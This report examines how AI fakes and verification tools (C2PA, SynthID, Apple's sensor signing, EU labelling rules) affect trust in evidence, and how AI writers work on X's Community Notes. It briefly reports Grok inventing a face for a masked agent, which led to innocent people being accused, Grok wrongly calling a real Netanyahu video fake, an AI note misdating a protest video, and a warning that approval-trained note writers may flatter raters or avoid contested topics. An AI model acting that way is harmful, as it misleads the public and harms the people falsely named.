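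The record is easy to lose because it is stored as data attached to the file. Ordinary attached data often disappears when people download a file or forward it in a messaging app, as Diário de Notícias' *Ataque aos 'deepfakes'* notes. An editing program that does not support the standard can also break the record. A missing record is therefore not evidence of fraud, as Root.cz's *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI* points out. The article also warns about false labels. Phones now use AI to sharpen and combine exposures, so a platform may put an "AI info" label on an ordinary photograph of a concert.

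Several large companies have adopted the C2PA standard, but few cameras use it by default. Google's Pixel 10 was the first phone with built-in C2PA records, according to daily.dev, and Google has been extending them to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10. OpenAI and TikTok also use the standard, and Meta plans to label Instagram pictures that were taken with a camera.

### Watermarks in the content itself

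A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture or sound. Google DeepMind's SynthID makes tiny changes to the pixels of an image or the frequencies of a recording, which people do not notice but matching software can find. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) states that the mark should survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots. In text, SynthID creates a statistical pattern by slightly favouring certain words over equally suitable ones, but rewording the text or translating it into another language and back can remove the pattern.

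A SynthID watermark is strong evidence that a participating AI system made or edited the file, but its absence proves very little, since the file could come from a camera or one of the many generators that do not use SynthID. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can also leave the watermark out.

Google had marked about 100 billion images and videos with SynthID by May 2026 and more than 180 billion by October, along with about 240,000 years of audio, according to UNIAN's *Google випустила новий інструмент для виявлення ШІ-контенту*. These totals do not measure the share of all AI-made media that carries the mark. OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao now use SynthID too, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Apple as a future partner.

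Checking has also become easier. In October 2026 Google opened its detector to everyone, not just selected partners. OpenAI's checker looks for both SynthID and C2PA records, but the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, notes that the tool does not yet handle video. Most people will never upload a clip to a checker, so watermarks will help the public mainly if platforms read them automatically and display the result.

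### Signing inside the camera

Apple (2026) objects that C2PA records begin only after a camera's software has processed the picture. Someone who controlled that software could insert a fake before the picture is signed, and a viewer would have no way to tell. Apple introduced a camera mode called Reference Image in September 2026 to address this.

In this mode, the sensor signs the pixels before any other part of the phone can change them, producing a kind of digital negative. If the photographer chooses to develop it, Apple's servers check that the signature came from a genuine sensor in the right phone, turn the data into a viewable picture and sign that picture. The photographer can still edit the ordinary version of the photo, and viewers can compare it with the signed reference version to see what changed.

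The system also narrows down when a photo was taken. The phone collects a signed time stamp from Apple every 15 minutes on average and requests another after the shot, so the photo must have been taken between the last stamp before the shot and the one after it. This would help expose real but old photographs presented as current news. The system does not rely on location, which protects photographers but does not help against false claims about where a photo was taken.

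Apple designed the signature in its Reference Image feature so that outsiders cannot tell whether two pictures came from the same phone. Apple can also revoke fraudulent pictures without exposing the photographer. Gregory (2026) considers this the most reliable capture method so far in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* He works at WITNESS, a human rights group whose staff began building similar tools about 15 years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as false.

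A signed photo proves what light reached the sensor, but an attacker could display an AI-made picture on a good monitor and photograph it. Apple runs a private AI check for signs of fraud in the sensor data, but Gregory notes that the company has not specified whether it looks for photographs of screens. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same objection and also pointed out that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

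The proof is attached to the reference version, so a photographer who shares only the ordinary photo does not share the proof. So far, the mode works only on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro models, and owners have to switch it on. According to Help Net Security's *Apple is building photo verification for the people who need it most* (2026), the mode was not available in China at launch, and people in the European Union could view reference images but not take them.

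### What European law now requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets different duties for providers and users of AI systems, as Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains. Companies that provide generative systems must mark their output in a machine-readable form. Organisations that use the systems must disclose deepfakes to the people who see them. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

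Most of these duties have applied since 2 August 2026. For systems on the market before that date, companies had until 2 December to start marking output. Companies that fail to comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

The law lets providers use attached records, watermarks or other techniques, and does not require them to mark content made before August, according to Interia's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów*. A voluntary code, published in June, gives more detailed guidance. Its first draft recommended several layers of marking, on the grounds that no single technique would be enough. This makes sense because a signed record holds more information than a watermark, but a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

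Ordinary viewers can't see the machine-readable marks, so the duty to label deepfakes visibly matters more to them. Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* explains that the disclosure must be clear and appear no later than when a person first sees or hears the content. The small, faint words on the synthetic James Talarico might not have met that standard. The European duty isn't limited to a 30-day window, as the Texas law is. It is lighter for satire and fiction.

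It is too early to measure compliance because the last deadline passed only days ago, but the rules have begun to influence companies. UNIAN reports that OpenAI announced watermarks for ChatGPT's text answers, though only for users in the EU. A covert campaign that runs its own model has little reason to comply and is hard to fine. The law is therefore likely to be more effective at labelling content from businesses that operate openly than at exposing people who hide their identity.

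### What changes as generators improve

Detectors that look for traces generators leave by accident are the most vulnerable to progress in AI. They rely on statistical differences between generated and real footage, which developers have an incentive to remove to make their generators' output more realistic. Retraining restores much of a detector's lost accuracy as long as some difference remains. If a generator's output ever matched real video completely, no detector that saw only the video could do better than chance.

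A watermark can identify an AI-generated image however realistic it looks, because the company that runs the generator adds the mark on purpose. But watermarks cover only the output of companies that add them. As open-weight generators improve, forgers sacrifice less quality by avoiding those companies, so unmarked fakes may become more convincing even while the number of marked files grows.

Signatures depend on secret keys and secure hardware, so more realistic fakes do not make them easier to forge. However, a camera can sign a photograph of a fake shown on a screen, and these photographs become harder to tell from real scenes as fakes and screens improve. Apple's fraud check is itself a detector that will need updating. Apart from this weakness, signing should hold up best as generators improve, provided that the keys stay secret.

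Forgers will avoid systems that mark fakes, while journalists and election officials have good reason to use systems that prove a picture is real. But a video of a crime filmed on an older phone carries no such proof, and after it has been forwarded a few times, a checker may find no more evidence of origin in it than in an unmarked fake.

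## Dismissing real evidence as fake, and the loss of trust

When genuine footage has no signed record of its origin, the person it incriminates can call it a deepfake. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. They also discussed a market for alibis, in which people would log their whole lives so they could disprove a fake, giving up much of their privacy. According to an essay from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, their theory implies that false claims of fakery become more convincing as the public learns more about deepfakes.

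*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that, in trials before the International Criminal Court, claiming that a recording is fake can have procedural value even if it doesn't persuade the judges. For example, a commander confronted with a video of an unlawful order might say that someone had cloned his voice. This would likely help him in part because the prosecution must spend time and money proving that the recording is genuine.

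### How fakes weaken a real video

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence, shows why the existence of fakes affects genuine footage. Let p be the probability that a viewer gives to an event before seeing any video of it. Let r be the chance that a video appears if the event happened, and f the chance that one appears if it did not. After seeing a video, the viewer should believe in the event with probability

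p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose the viewer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the event happened, and r is 0.5. If convincing fakes are rare and f is 0.01, the video raises the viewer's belief to about 93% (0.1/0.108). If f is 0.25, the same video raises it only to about 33% (0.1/0.3). If f reached 0.5, a video would be as likely without the event as with it, so the viewer's belief would stay at 20%.

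Guilty and innocent politicians both deny accusations, so a denial alone is weak evidence of innocence. But a politician who mentions deepfakes can raise the viewer's estimate of f. If that estimate rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the viewer's confidence falls from 93% to 71%.

More footage can make up for the loss. When f is 0.25, each independent video doubles the odds that the event happened, so six would restore the confidence that one video used to give. The videos have to come from separate witnesses, because one forger can make six as easily as one.

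The formula also shows how a society could lose the ability to settle arguments. Suppose a politician's supporter is 5% sure that a scandal happened and an opponent is 80% sure. When f is 0.01, a video takes them to about 72% and 99%, so both now think the scandal probably happened. When f is 0.25, they end up at about 10% and 89%, slightly further apart than they began. *The Generative AI Paradox* warns of this outcome, in which societies rationally discount digital evidence and face an "epistemic tax", the extra work of establishing what happened.

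### Politicians who deny real scandals

Real people may not reason this way. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether false denials work in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some watched a video, and others read a text version based on its transcript. None of the politicians was still in office or running for office.

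In four of the experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three versions, in which the politician did not respond, dismissed the story by saying how hard it is to know what is true these days, or dismissed it as an attack by political opponents. The researchers wrote the denials, modelling them on real ones, and told participants so afterwards.

Both kinds of denial worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations, which political psychologists consider a medium-sized effect. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a denial. Even people from the opposing party became more favourable towards the politician.

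The denials mostly failed against video. Two experiments each tested both kinds of denial, and three of the four comparisons showed no detectable gain in support. The exception was in the November 2022 experiment, where blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. That experiment differed from the February 2021 one in several ways that could explain the result. Only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22%. It also took place just after an election, when party loyalties may have been stronger, and recruited people through a different website. The wording of the denials may also have contributed to the gap between text and video, because calling a video a deepfake means claiming that somebody went to the trouble of making one, while a written report could be false by mistake.

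The fifth experiment, which used only text, weakens the idea that the dividend depends on AI. Claiming misinformation earned politicians more support than apologising did, by 0.10 standard deviations. Its advantage over a plain denial was only 0.06, which could be due to chance. Liars may therefore gain little more by claiming misinformation than by saying "I never said that". Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials may also work better now than they once did, but their data cannot show whether this is true. According to a summary of the paper, they also found that fact-checking can eliminate the politician's gains (Schiff and colleagues).

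### Whether better fakes have changed the result for video

These experiments ended before convincing AI video became widely available. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a newer test, run in early 2024. In it, 182 people in Germany, most of them students, watched a real clip of an American state politician slurring a speech, then read either an apology or a claim that the clip was a deepfake. Compared with those who read the apology, those who read the deepfake claim were more inclined to think the video had been manipulated. They also rated the politician's leadership higher, at about 4.2 out of 7 against 3.0.

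The apparent dividend for video is measured against an apology, which is a poor baseline because it confirms that the politician was drunk at work. Only about a sixth of denial's advantage came from participants believing the clip was fake. This result doesn't conflict with the earlier video experiments, which compared denial with silence, a response Grohmann and colleagues did not test. Their participants were also less likely to have seen the footage before, whereas about half the videos in the American study were somewhat familiar to respondents.

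A false accusation can also come from someone other than the politician. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed people a genuine speech about the European Union's climate plans, followed by a bogus fact-check that called it either inaccurate or a deepfake. Both accusations made the video seem less credible, and the effect was still present three days later. Neither changed people's views on the policy. Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the accusation of inaccuracy.

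Outside the laboratory, people do not always believe a politician who dismisses real evidence as fake. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that AI had produced a recording of his voice, but investigators found the recording authentic. One commenter told him that he was not important enough for anyone to fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found from public reactions that his claim deceived relatively fewer people than an actual deepfake did.

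This evidence doesn't show whether better fakes have made it easier to deny real video. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the American comparison between denial and silence with people who are used to the video generators of 2026.

### The shootings in Minneapolis

In January 2026 federal immigration agents killed two people in Minneapolis, and real and synthetic images of both deaths spread together. On 7 January a masked agent of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot Renee Good, 37, in her car. NPR (2026) reports that X users asked the chatbot Grok to "unmask" the agent seen in eyewitness videos, and that a face generated in response circulated within hours. No software can recover a face that the camera never recorded, so the features were invented. People then attached names to the face, and IBTimes UK's *AI Misidentification Surge After Renee Good Shooting* reports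 that innocent people, including a newspaper publisher, were accused.

On 24 January, agents shot Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse. The Department of Homeland Security said he had approached officers with a handgun. Videos from several angles show him holding a phone, and show an agent taking a gun from Pretti's belt before the shooting.

An AI-altered frame from this footage then spread, in which Pretti seems to hold a gun. *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, a PolitiFact fact-check (Briceño, 2026), reports that Google's invisible watermark identified the image as made with its Gemini model. The image also showed a kneeling officer without a head. Whoever made it may only have asked for a sharper version of a blurry screenshot.

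A retired American general shared the picture in response to officials' statements about the shooting. While condemning the killing in the Senate, the Democratic senator Dick Durbin displayed an AI-enhanced image of the scene, and his office later said staff had not realised it was altered, according to AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026). People on both sides of the argument thus used synthetic pictures of the event even though they had plenty of real footage.

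Days later, people who sympathised with Pretti dismissed a genuine video of him as fake. Biesecker and Bedayn (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *11 days before he was shot and killed by ICE, Alex Pretti*, that it showed him kicking out the tail light of a federal vehicle on 13 January before agents forced him to the ground. The commentary *“That's AI” (It Isn’t)* lists the evidence that the video was real: his family's spokesperson identified him, the BBC's facial recognition check gave a 97% match, and a lawyer at the scene had filmed the same confrontation. Commenters still called it "AI slop", and one said they would discount it unless two witnesses testified under oath.

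Here, viewers used a general fact about AI to reject unwelcome footage, so the people accused of wrongdoing did not have to deny anything themselves. The quoted comments do not show how common this was. Thompson, Hsu and Myers report in the New York Times article *ICE shootings have exposed how AI is deepening America’s political crisis* that people widely dismissed real material as AI, but they give no count either.

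Anyone who told a friend that the Pretti picture was fake also risked seeming to side with the agents, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti’s killing is the latest altered photo*. The White House itself posted an altered photograph of an arrested activist, Nekima Levy Armstrong, that made her appear to be in distress. Gooch (2026) reports in *AI fakes on Minneapolis and Venezuela are spreading like wildfire* that the forensic specialist Hany Farid said such posts make it harder for the public to trust anything the White House shares. In terms of Bayes' rule, the government had raised f for its own pictures.

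### What voters made of the footage

Most voters still gave weight to real video despite the fakes. In Quinnipiac University's *Majority of Voters Think Fatal Shooting of Minneapolis Woman by ICE Agent Was Not Justified* (2026), 82% had seen a video of Good's death, 53% considered the shooting unjustified and 35% considered it justified. In a second poll, after Pretti's death, 78% had seen a video, 62% considered the shooting unjustified and 22% considered it justified, according to The Independent. Only 25% of voters in that poll, Quinnipiac University's *61% of Voters Think the Trump Administration Has Not Given an Honest Account* (2026), thought the administration's account was honest.

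In a YouGov survey, 66% of people who had watched a video of Pretti's death said the shooting was unjustified and 21% said it was justified, compared with 55% and 18% of Americans as a whole. This does not prove that the footage changed their minds, because people who already cared may have been more likely to watch it. Republicans were still about twice as likely to call the shooting justified as unjustified (41% to 21%). But the official account, which conflicted with video from several witnesses, did not convince most Americans. Having several independent recordings also helps when any single one might be fake, because they are less likely to all be fake.

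### A prime minister who could not prove he was alive

Extra footage helps much less when it all comes from the person under suspicion. On 12 March 2026, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu appeared in a video about the conflict with Iran. A blurry still seemed to show six fingers on one hand, and people online concluded that the video was AI-generated and that he must be dead. The fact-checkers Snopes and PolitiFact explained that the apparent extra finger was the bulge of his palm.

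*Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) recounts that Grok then told users the video was AI-generated and cited the six fingers as evidence. Each further attempt by Netanyahu's team to show that he was alive met new claims of fabrication. Anyone who thought the team had faked the first video had no reason to trust the next, so the videos did not count as independent evidence. The popular advice to look for deformed hands also did harm, because it gave people a reason to reject a real recording.

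This danger predates today's video generators. Schiff and colleagues cite the case of Gabon, where an allegation that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped spur an unsuccessful coup. Honest leaders may need to convince people that a real recording is real or a fake one is fake, and the researchers suspect that there is no "truth-teller's dividend" to help them.

### What warnings do to belief in true content

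Warning people about deepfakes can make them doubt real videos too. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two online experiments in which some people received information about deepfakes before watching political videos. The information made them more likely to disbelieve both real and manipulated videos, but no better at telling them apart.

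By contrast, a later study found that both written information and interactive games made people better at spotting AI-generated video and audio of politicians, according to an article by one of its researchers in the Conway Daily Sun.

Such findings depend heavily on how researchers measure accuracy. Suppose people watch 100 fakes and 100 real videos, and call 50 of the fakes and 20 of the real ones fake. After a warning, they call 65 of the fakes and 35 of the real ones fake. They catch 15 more fakes but also reject 15 more real videos, so their total of correct answers is 130 both times. The warning has made them more suspicious but no more accurate. Where fakes and real videos are equally common, a training programme is worth having if it increases the number of fakes caught by more than the number of real videos rejected. In an ordinary feed, where most footage is probably real, even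 a small rise in the rate of wrongful rejections could outweigh the benefit of catching more fakes.

### How much of the distrust comes from AI

Trust in media and government was low before people could generate convincing videos at home. In the experiments of 2021 and 2022, only 23% to 33% of participants who saw no denial said they trusted the media. In a 2019 survey that Schiff and colleagues cite, 89% of Americans said they came across made-up news at least sometimes. Politicians were also already dismissing evidence as fake. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos, and Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, dismissed an Amnesty International report because "you can forge anything these days".

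Party loyalty also explains part of the doubt. In autumn 2020, Barari, Lucas and Munger ran two survey experiments with 5,724 Americans. People were more likely to doubt a scandal when it reflected badly on their own party, whatever the supporting evidence, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Without AI, some of those who called the tail-light video fake might have found another reason to reject it.

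The most direct tests have found that false claims of fakery have little effect on general trust. Such claims did not lower trust in the media compared with silence in the American experiments, or compared with an apology in the German one. In the American experiment that used apologies as a baseline, trust was lower after denials of both kinds, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the reporters were right. German participants who thought the real clip was fake also trusted the media less (a correlation of −0.20), though their distrust could as easily have caused that judgement as resulted from it. All these tests used only one or two claims, and years of hearing that everything might be fake could still lower trust.

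Comparisons over time are harder to interpret. Thompson and colleagues contrast Minneapolis in 2026 with the murder of George Floyd there in 2020, when a notable video claiming that his death was faked was shared only 100 times on Facebook. Two false images of Pretti drew 1.4 million and 1 million views. But views and shares are different measures, and platforms had cut back their moderation in the meantime. The more widely viewed image was a picture of somebody else in a pink dress, with only a false caption added.

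The 2026 polls do not isolate AI's contribution either, and their questions were about two shootings, not trust in general. The 61% who thought the administration's account of Pretti's death was dishonest had good reason, because genuine footage contradicted it. In that case, distrust of the government went together with belief in the video.

### Healthy doubt, trusted outlets and withdrawal

If fakes have become common, people ought to believe an unsupported video less than they used to. A viewer who still assumes that f is 0.01 when it has risen to 0.25 will be 93% confident when only 33% is warranted. Hugo Mercier's argument that people protect themselves by becoming suspicious applies here, since a viewer loses little by being wary of an anonymous clip. *The Generative AI Paradox* treats credulity and cynicism as two separate failures. People can avoid both by basing their belief on who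 filmed a video and who has confirmed it.

The people who rejected the tail-light video stayed certain it was fake even after several organisations had confirmed the footage, so they were not sceptical in that sense. Scepticism is healthy when some obtainable evidence would end it. People who demand sworn testimony before accepting a street video are setting a standard that almost no news could meet, and they seldom apply it to footage that suits them.

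Doubt could send audiences back to newsrooms that check their material. DW's *Fact check* (2026) quotes a media literacy adviser who recommends turning to such newsrooms and looking for other camera angles. She also warns that verified fact-checks tend to reach fewer people than the viral falsehoods they correct. In the same article, Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, an American think-tank, says that people who cannot tell real content from fake often avoid the news. Her claim is plausible, but it is an expert's opinion without supporting figures.

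About four in five voters in the Minneapolis polls had watched a video of each shooting, which is a small piece of evidence that people have not withdrawn from the news altogether. The polls do not show whether voters watched on a news site or in a feed full of fakes. Both deaths were also national news, and people who look up footage of a killing may still ignore the news on an ordinary day.

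## AI-written fact-checks on X's Community Notes

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, puts fact-checks directly beneath the posts they correct. X, then called Twitter, began testing it in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers wrote all the notes until September 2025, when X began admitting AI writers. By May 2026, AI was writing about half of the notes that the public saw, although human volunteers still decided which notes appeared.

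### How a note reaches the public

Contributors must have used X for at least six months, verified a phone number and kept a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). Each note goes through four steps.

1. A contributor writes a short note on a post they consider misleading, normally with a link to a source.
2. Other contributors rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0.
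3. An algorithm turns the ratings into a score, which is high only if people who usually disagree with each other approve of the note.
4. If the score is above 0.4, everyone on X can see the note. Otherwise, only contributors can.

About 9% of notes became visible, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), whose data now run to June 2026. Another 87% did not receive enough ratings from a wide enough range of people for a verdict, and raters rejected the rest.

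### The rating model

The algorithm treats each rating as a sum of four parts, an approach that De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, also used in their own analysis:

rating ≈ m + r + n + (v × w)

Here m is the average of all ratings, r is how generous this rater usually is, and n is the note's own score. The last part raises the rating when the rater's viewpoint (v) and the note's slant (w) lean the same way, and lowers it when they lean in opposite directions. The algorithm estimates v and w from past ratings rather than from anyone's stated politics, but v closely matches political leaning.

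Suppose m is 0.4, every rater is equally generous (r = 0), left-leaning raters have v = −1 and right-leaning raters have v = 1. All the left-leaning raters rate note A helpful (1) and all the right-leaning raters rate it not helpful (0). This gives n = 0.1 and w = −0.5, since 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0. Left-leaning raters all give note B a 1 and right-leaning raters give it an average of 0.8, so n = 0.5 and w = −0.1. Only note B passes the threshold of 0.4 for n.

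Now suppose that 90 of note A's 100 raters lean left. The note would win an ordinary vote by 90 to 10, but its n is still 0.1, because its slant explains why the left likes it and the score includes only approval that a match in viewpoint can't explain.

The real algorithm also pulls every score towards zero. This affects notes with few ratings most, so a good note that few people rate will stay hidden. For example, if a note with k ratings kept k/(k + 5) of its score (the 5 is an invented figure), Note B would score 0.25 after 5 ratings and 0.45 after 45.

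### How AI writers research and submit notes

Anyone with a verified email address and phone number can build an AI writer, as long as the X account they use for it is not already a contributor. X's own paper, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), describes how the system works. A new writer first submits 50 test notes, which software checks for broken links, abuse and opinionated wording. X then sends the writer posts that users have flagged by requesting a note or asking the chatbot Grok whether the post is true.

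A new AI writer can submit up to 10 notes a day. Its daily limit then depends on its success rate, which is the share of its notes that become visible minus the share that raters reject. A success rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and a rate of 20% allows 500.

Li and Bakker, two researchers at MIT, built their own AI note writer and described its design in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). A Grok model searches the web and X for evidence, with instructions to look for sources from across the political spectrum. GPT-5-mini then decides whether the post needs a note. It skipped 29% of posts because they were unlikely to mislead anyone and 7% because there was too little evidence. For the rest, it wrote a note, and software checked the links, length and tone.

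X's own system, the Community Writer, also uses models to predict how raters will judge notes. One model estimates which posts are likely to get a visible note, and others discard weak drafts. After submission, another model checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

X trained parts of this system on notes that people had found helpful. Barnes warned that training on approval can produce flattery. Flattering one side does not work here because a note needs approval from both sides, but an AI writer can raise its success rate by avoiding subjects on which they disagree.

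Since February 2026, X has also let people and AI write notes together. Grok drafts a note and contributors suggest changes. De and colleagues found that these suggestions improved the notes, but only 1.8% of the notes became visible. The typical collaborative note had 5 raters, compared with 12 for notes by AI alone and 23 for notes by humans alone.

### Whether raters prefer AI notes

Li and Bakker ran their AI note writer from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. The human notes did better on the simplest measure, since 18.0% of them became visible, compared with 13.1% of the AI notes.

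That comparison is biased against the AI, which could write a note only after users had flagged a post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note, and notes with fewer ratings get lower scores.

The researchers corrected for this in two ways. They first compared individual ratings, which don't depend on how many other people rated the note. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. The researchers then reran X's algorithm using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18. A slightly larger share of the AI notes would also have become visible, but that difference could be due to chance.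 The correction is incomplete, because someone who read the human note first may have judged the AI note differently.

Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, found a much larger advantage. He wrote the study for the R Street Institute, a think-tank that opposes European-style rules on content moderation. From September 2025 to March 2026, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, and 18.0% of them became visible, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that received a verdict, raters approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones.

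Some of this gap arises because AI writers can submit notes only on posts they classify as misleading, while about 18% of human notes argued that a post was not misleading. Leaving those notes out would raise the human rate to 11% at most. The choice of posts probably explains more of the gap. In Li and Bakker's data, 18.0% of human notes on posts that an AI writer had also chosen became visible, twice the overall human rate. People therefore seem to do about as well as AI when they write about the same kind of post.

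Other analyses have found no clear advantage for AI. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University reported in CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) that raters found AI notes helpful about as often as human ones. Its analysis covered the first two months, when AI writers had produced fewer than 2,000 notes by Purnell's count and over three-quarters of all new notes had no verdict. Quality also varied greatly between AI writers, so an average depends on which were most active. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, found that about 9% of the notes by X's own AI writers became visible, counting notes they had deleted, and that some of the most prolific human writers did better.

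| Study | Notes compared | AI notes visible | Human notes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | One AI writer and humans, same set of posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Purnell | All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | Notes from early February to early May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| DiResta | X's own AI writers, including deleted notes | about 9% | no figure |

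Across the datasets, raters praise AI notes for their sources and neutral language, but often say the note was not needed. In Li and Bakker's data, raters gave this reason in 37% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 26% for human notes. AI writers also tend to take jokes literally. Purnell describes one that correctly identified where a meme character came from, although the post was only joking about it.

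AI does have a clear advantage in using less of the volunteers' time. By Purnell's count, each visible AI note took 304 ratings, compared with 908 for each visible human note. He estimates that AI writers would have had about twice as many visible notes if people had rated all the neglected ones. His estimate assumes that the neglected notes were as good as the rated ones, which is doubtful because people choose what to rate.

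### What AI adds, and whether people write less

Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes that became visible each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of visible ones, while its notes received 22% of the ratings. When it and another writer both wrote notes on a post, it wrote first 60% of the time. Among posts with a visible note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from humans.

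X's engineers conclude that AI adds to what people write, but judging by their figures, it also seems to replace some of it. If people had kept writing 100 visible notes a day while the total rose to 186, AI would have written 86, or 46%. According to DiResta, though, X's own AI accounts wrote 55% of visible notes in September, which leaves at most 84 a day written by people. The number of visible human notes therefore seems to have fallen by at least 16%.

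This could mean that volunteers became discouraged, or that they saw a good AI note and felt no need to write another. Purnell's data up to March 2026 fit the second explanation better, since people kept proposing roughly 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month. Volunteers had also begun leaving sooner even before AI arrived. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 40% of people who wrote their first note in late 2023 were still writing a year later, compared with 34% of those who started in early 2024.

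A comparison of new writers whose first note just passed the threshold for publication with those whose note just missed it left it unclear whether publication made people more likely to write another. If publication does little to motivate volunteers, losing visibility to AI may not drive many of them away.

### Who runs the AI writers

In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator, a news site that investigates online deception. Nobody outside X knew who ran most of them. Purnell warned that many corrections would disappear if a few operators stopped, and that any bias the operators shared could affect what millions of people read.

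In the autumn, X's paper and the code released with it revealed that X itself ran the accounts that wrote most of the published AI notes. DiResta, who studies online influence, calculated that six accounts running the Community Writer produced more than 90% of all AI notes in September. She points out that X created Community Notes so that users, not the company, would decide what counted as misinformation. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told Indicator that the growing number of visible AI notes shows that people value them.

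The Community Writer has to follow the same rules as any other AI writer, but X can search its own posts and run Grok without paying the fees it charges outsiders. In June, the Community Writer's accounts drafted notes about 240,000 times, which led to about 3,600 visible notes. An unpaid volunteer who had to pay those fees could hardly afford to discard so many drafts.

Because notes need approval from raters on both sides, an operator can't easily publish slanted ones. But an operator can still ignore certain posts, since raters only judge notes that someone has written. Other writers can fill such gaps, which is a good reason to keep humans and independent AI writers involved. Nobody has shown that X's AI writer avoids particular people or topics. Outsiders could check, since X publishes the data on all proposed notes.

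### If AI accounts also rate the notes

Human raters have caught some obvious AI errors. CJR describes two notes that treated Donald Trump as a former president during his second term, and raters kept both hidden. But hidden notes can still spread false claims. In October 2025 an AI writer wrongly claimed that a video of a huge protest in Boston was from 2017. The note never became visible to the public, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

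This safeguard depends on the raters being real people with independent opinions. X's rules let AI write notes but leave the rating to humans, so the danger is coordinated fake accounts posing as human contributors. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested the algorithm on more than 15,000 simulated datasets. The algorithm failed completely when between 5% and 20% of raters acted in bad faith, depending on how polarised the other raters were. Coordinated raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted and leave other notes almost untouched, which would make the attack harder to notice.

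About 605,000 people write or rate notes in a given month, so 5% of them would be roughly 30,000 accounts, each with a verified phone number and six months of history. That would be expensive, but an attacker who cared about only a few posts could use all their accounts on those posts. The typical AI note has 12 raters, and a few dozen fake accounts would outnumber them.

X could also openly let AI rate notes, which would relieve the shortage of ratings. But if the raters and writers were similar models, they would tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that a note was right.

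### How many posts get a note, and how soon

An AI writer cannot start a note until the post enters its feed. Miller and colleagues found that the median post was about 3 hours old when it entered the largest feed, which only writers with a good record can use, and about 10 hours old when it entered the smallest. According to Purnell, among notes that got a verdict, the median wait for it was 6.0 hours for AI-written notes and 6.3 hours for human-written ones. As a rough guide, an AI note therefore appears at least nine hours after the post. A faster model would barely shorten this delay, because most of it comes from waiting for people to flag the post and rate the note.

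Notes do reduce the spread of a post once they appear. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note was attached, and another that estimated a 62% reduction in spread. The effect on a post's total spread also depends on how much of it happens before the note:

reduction in total spread = (1 − share of spread before the note) × 46%

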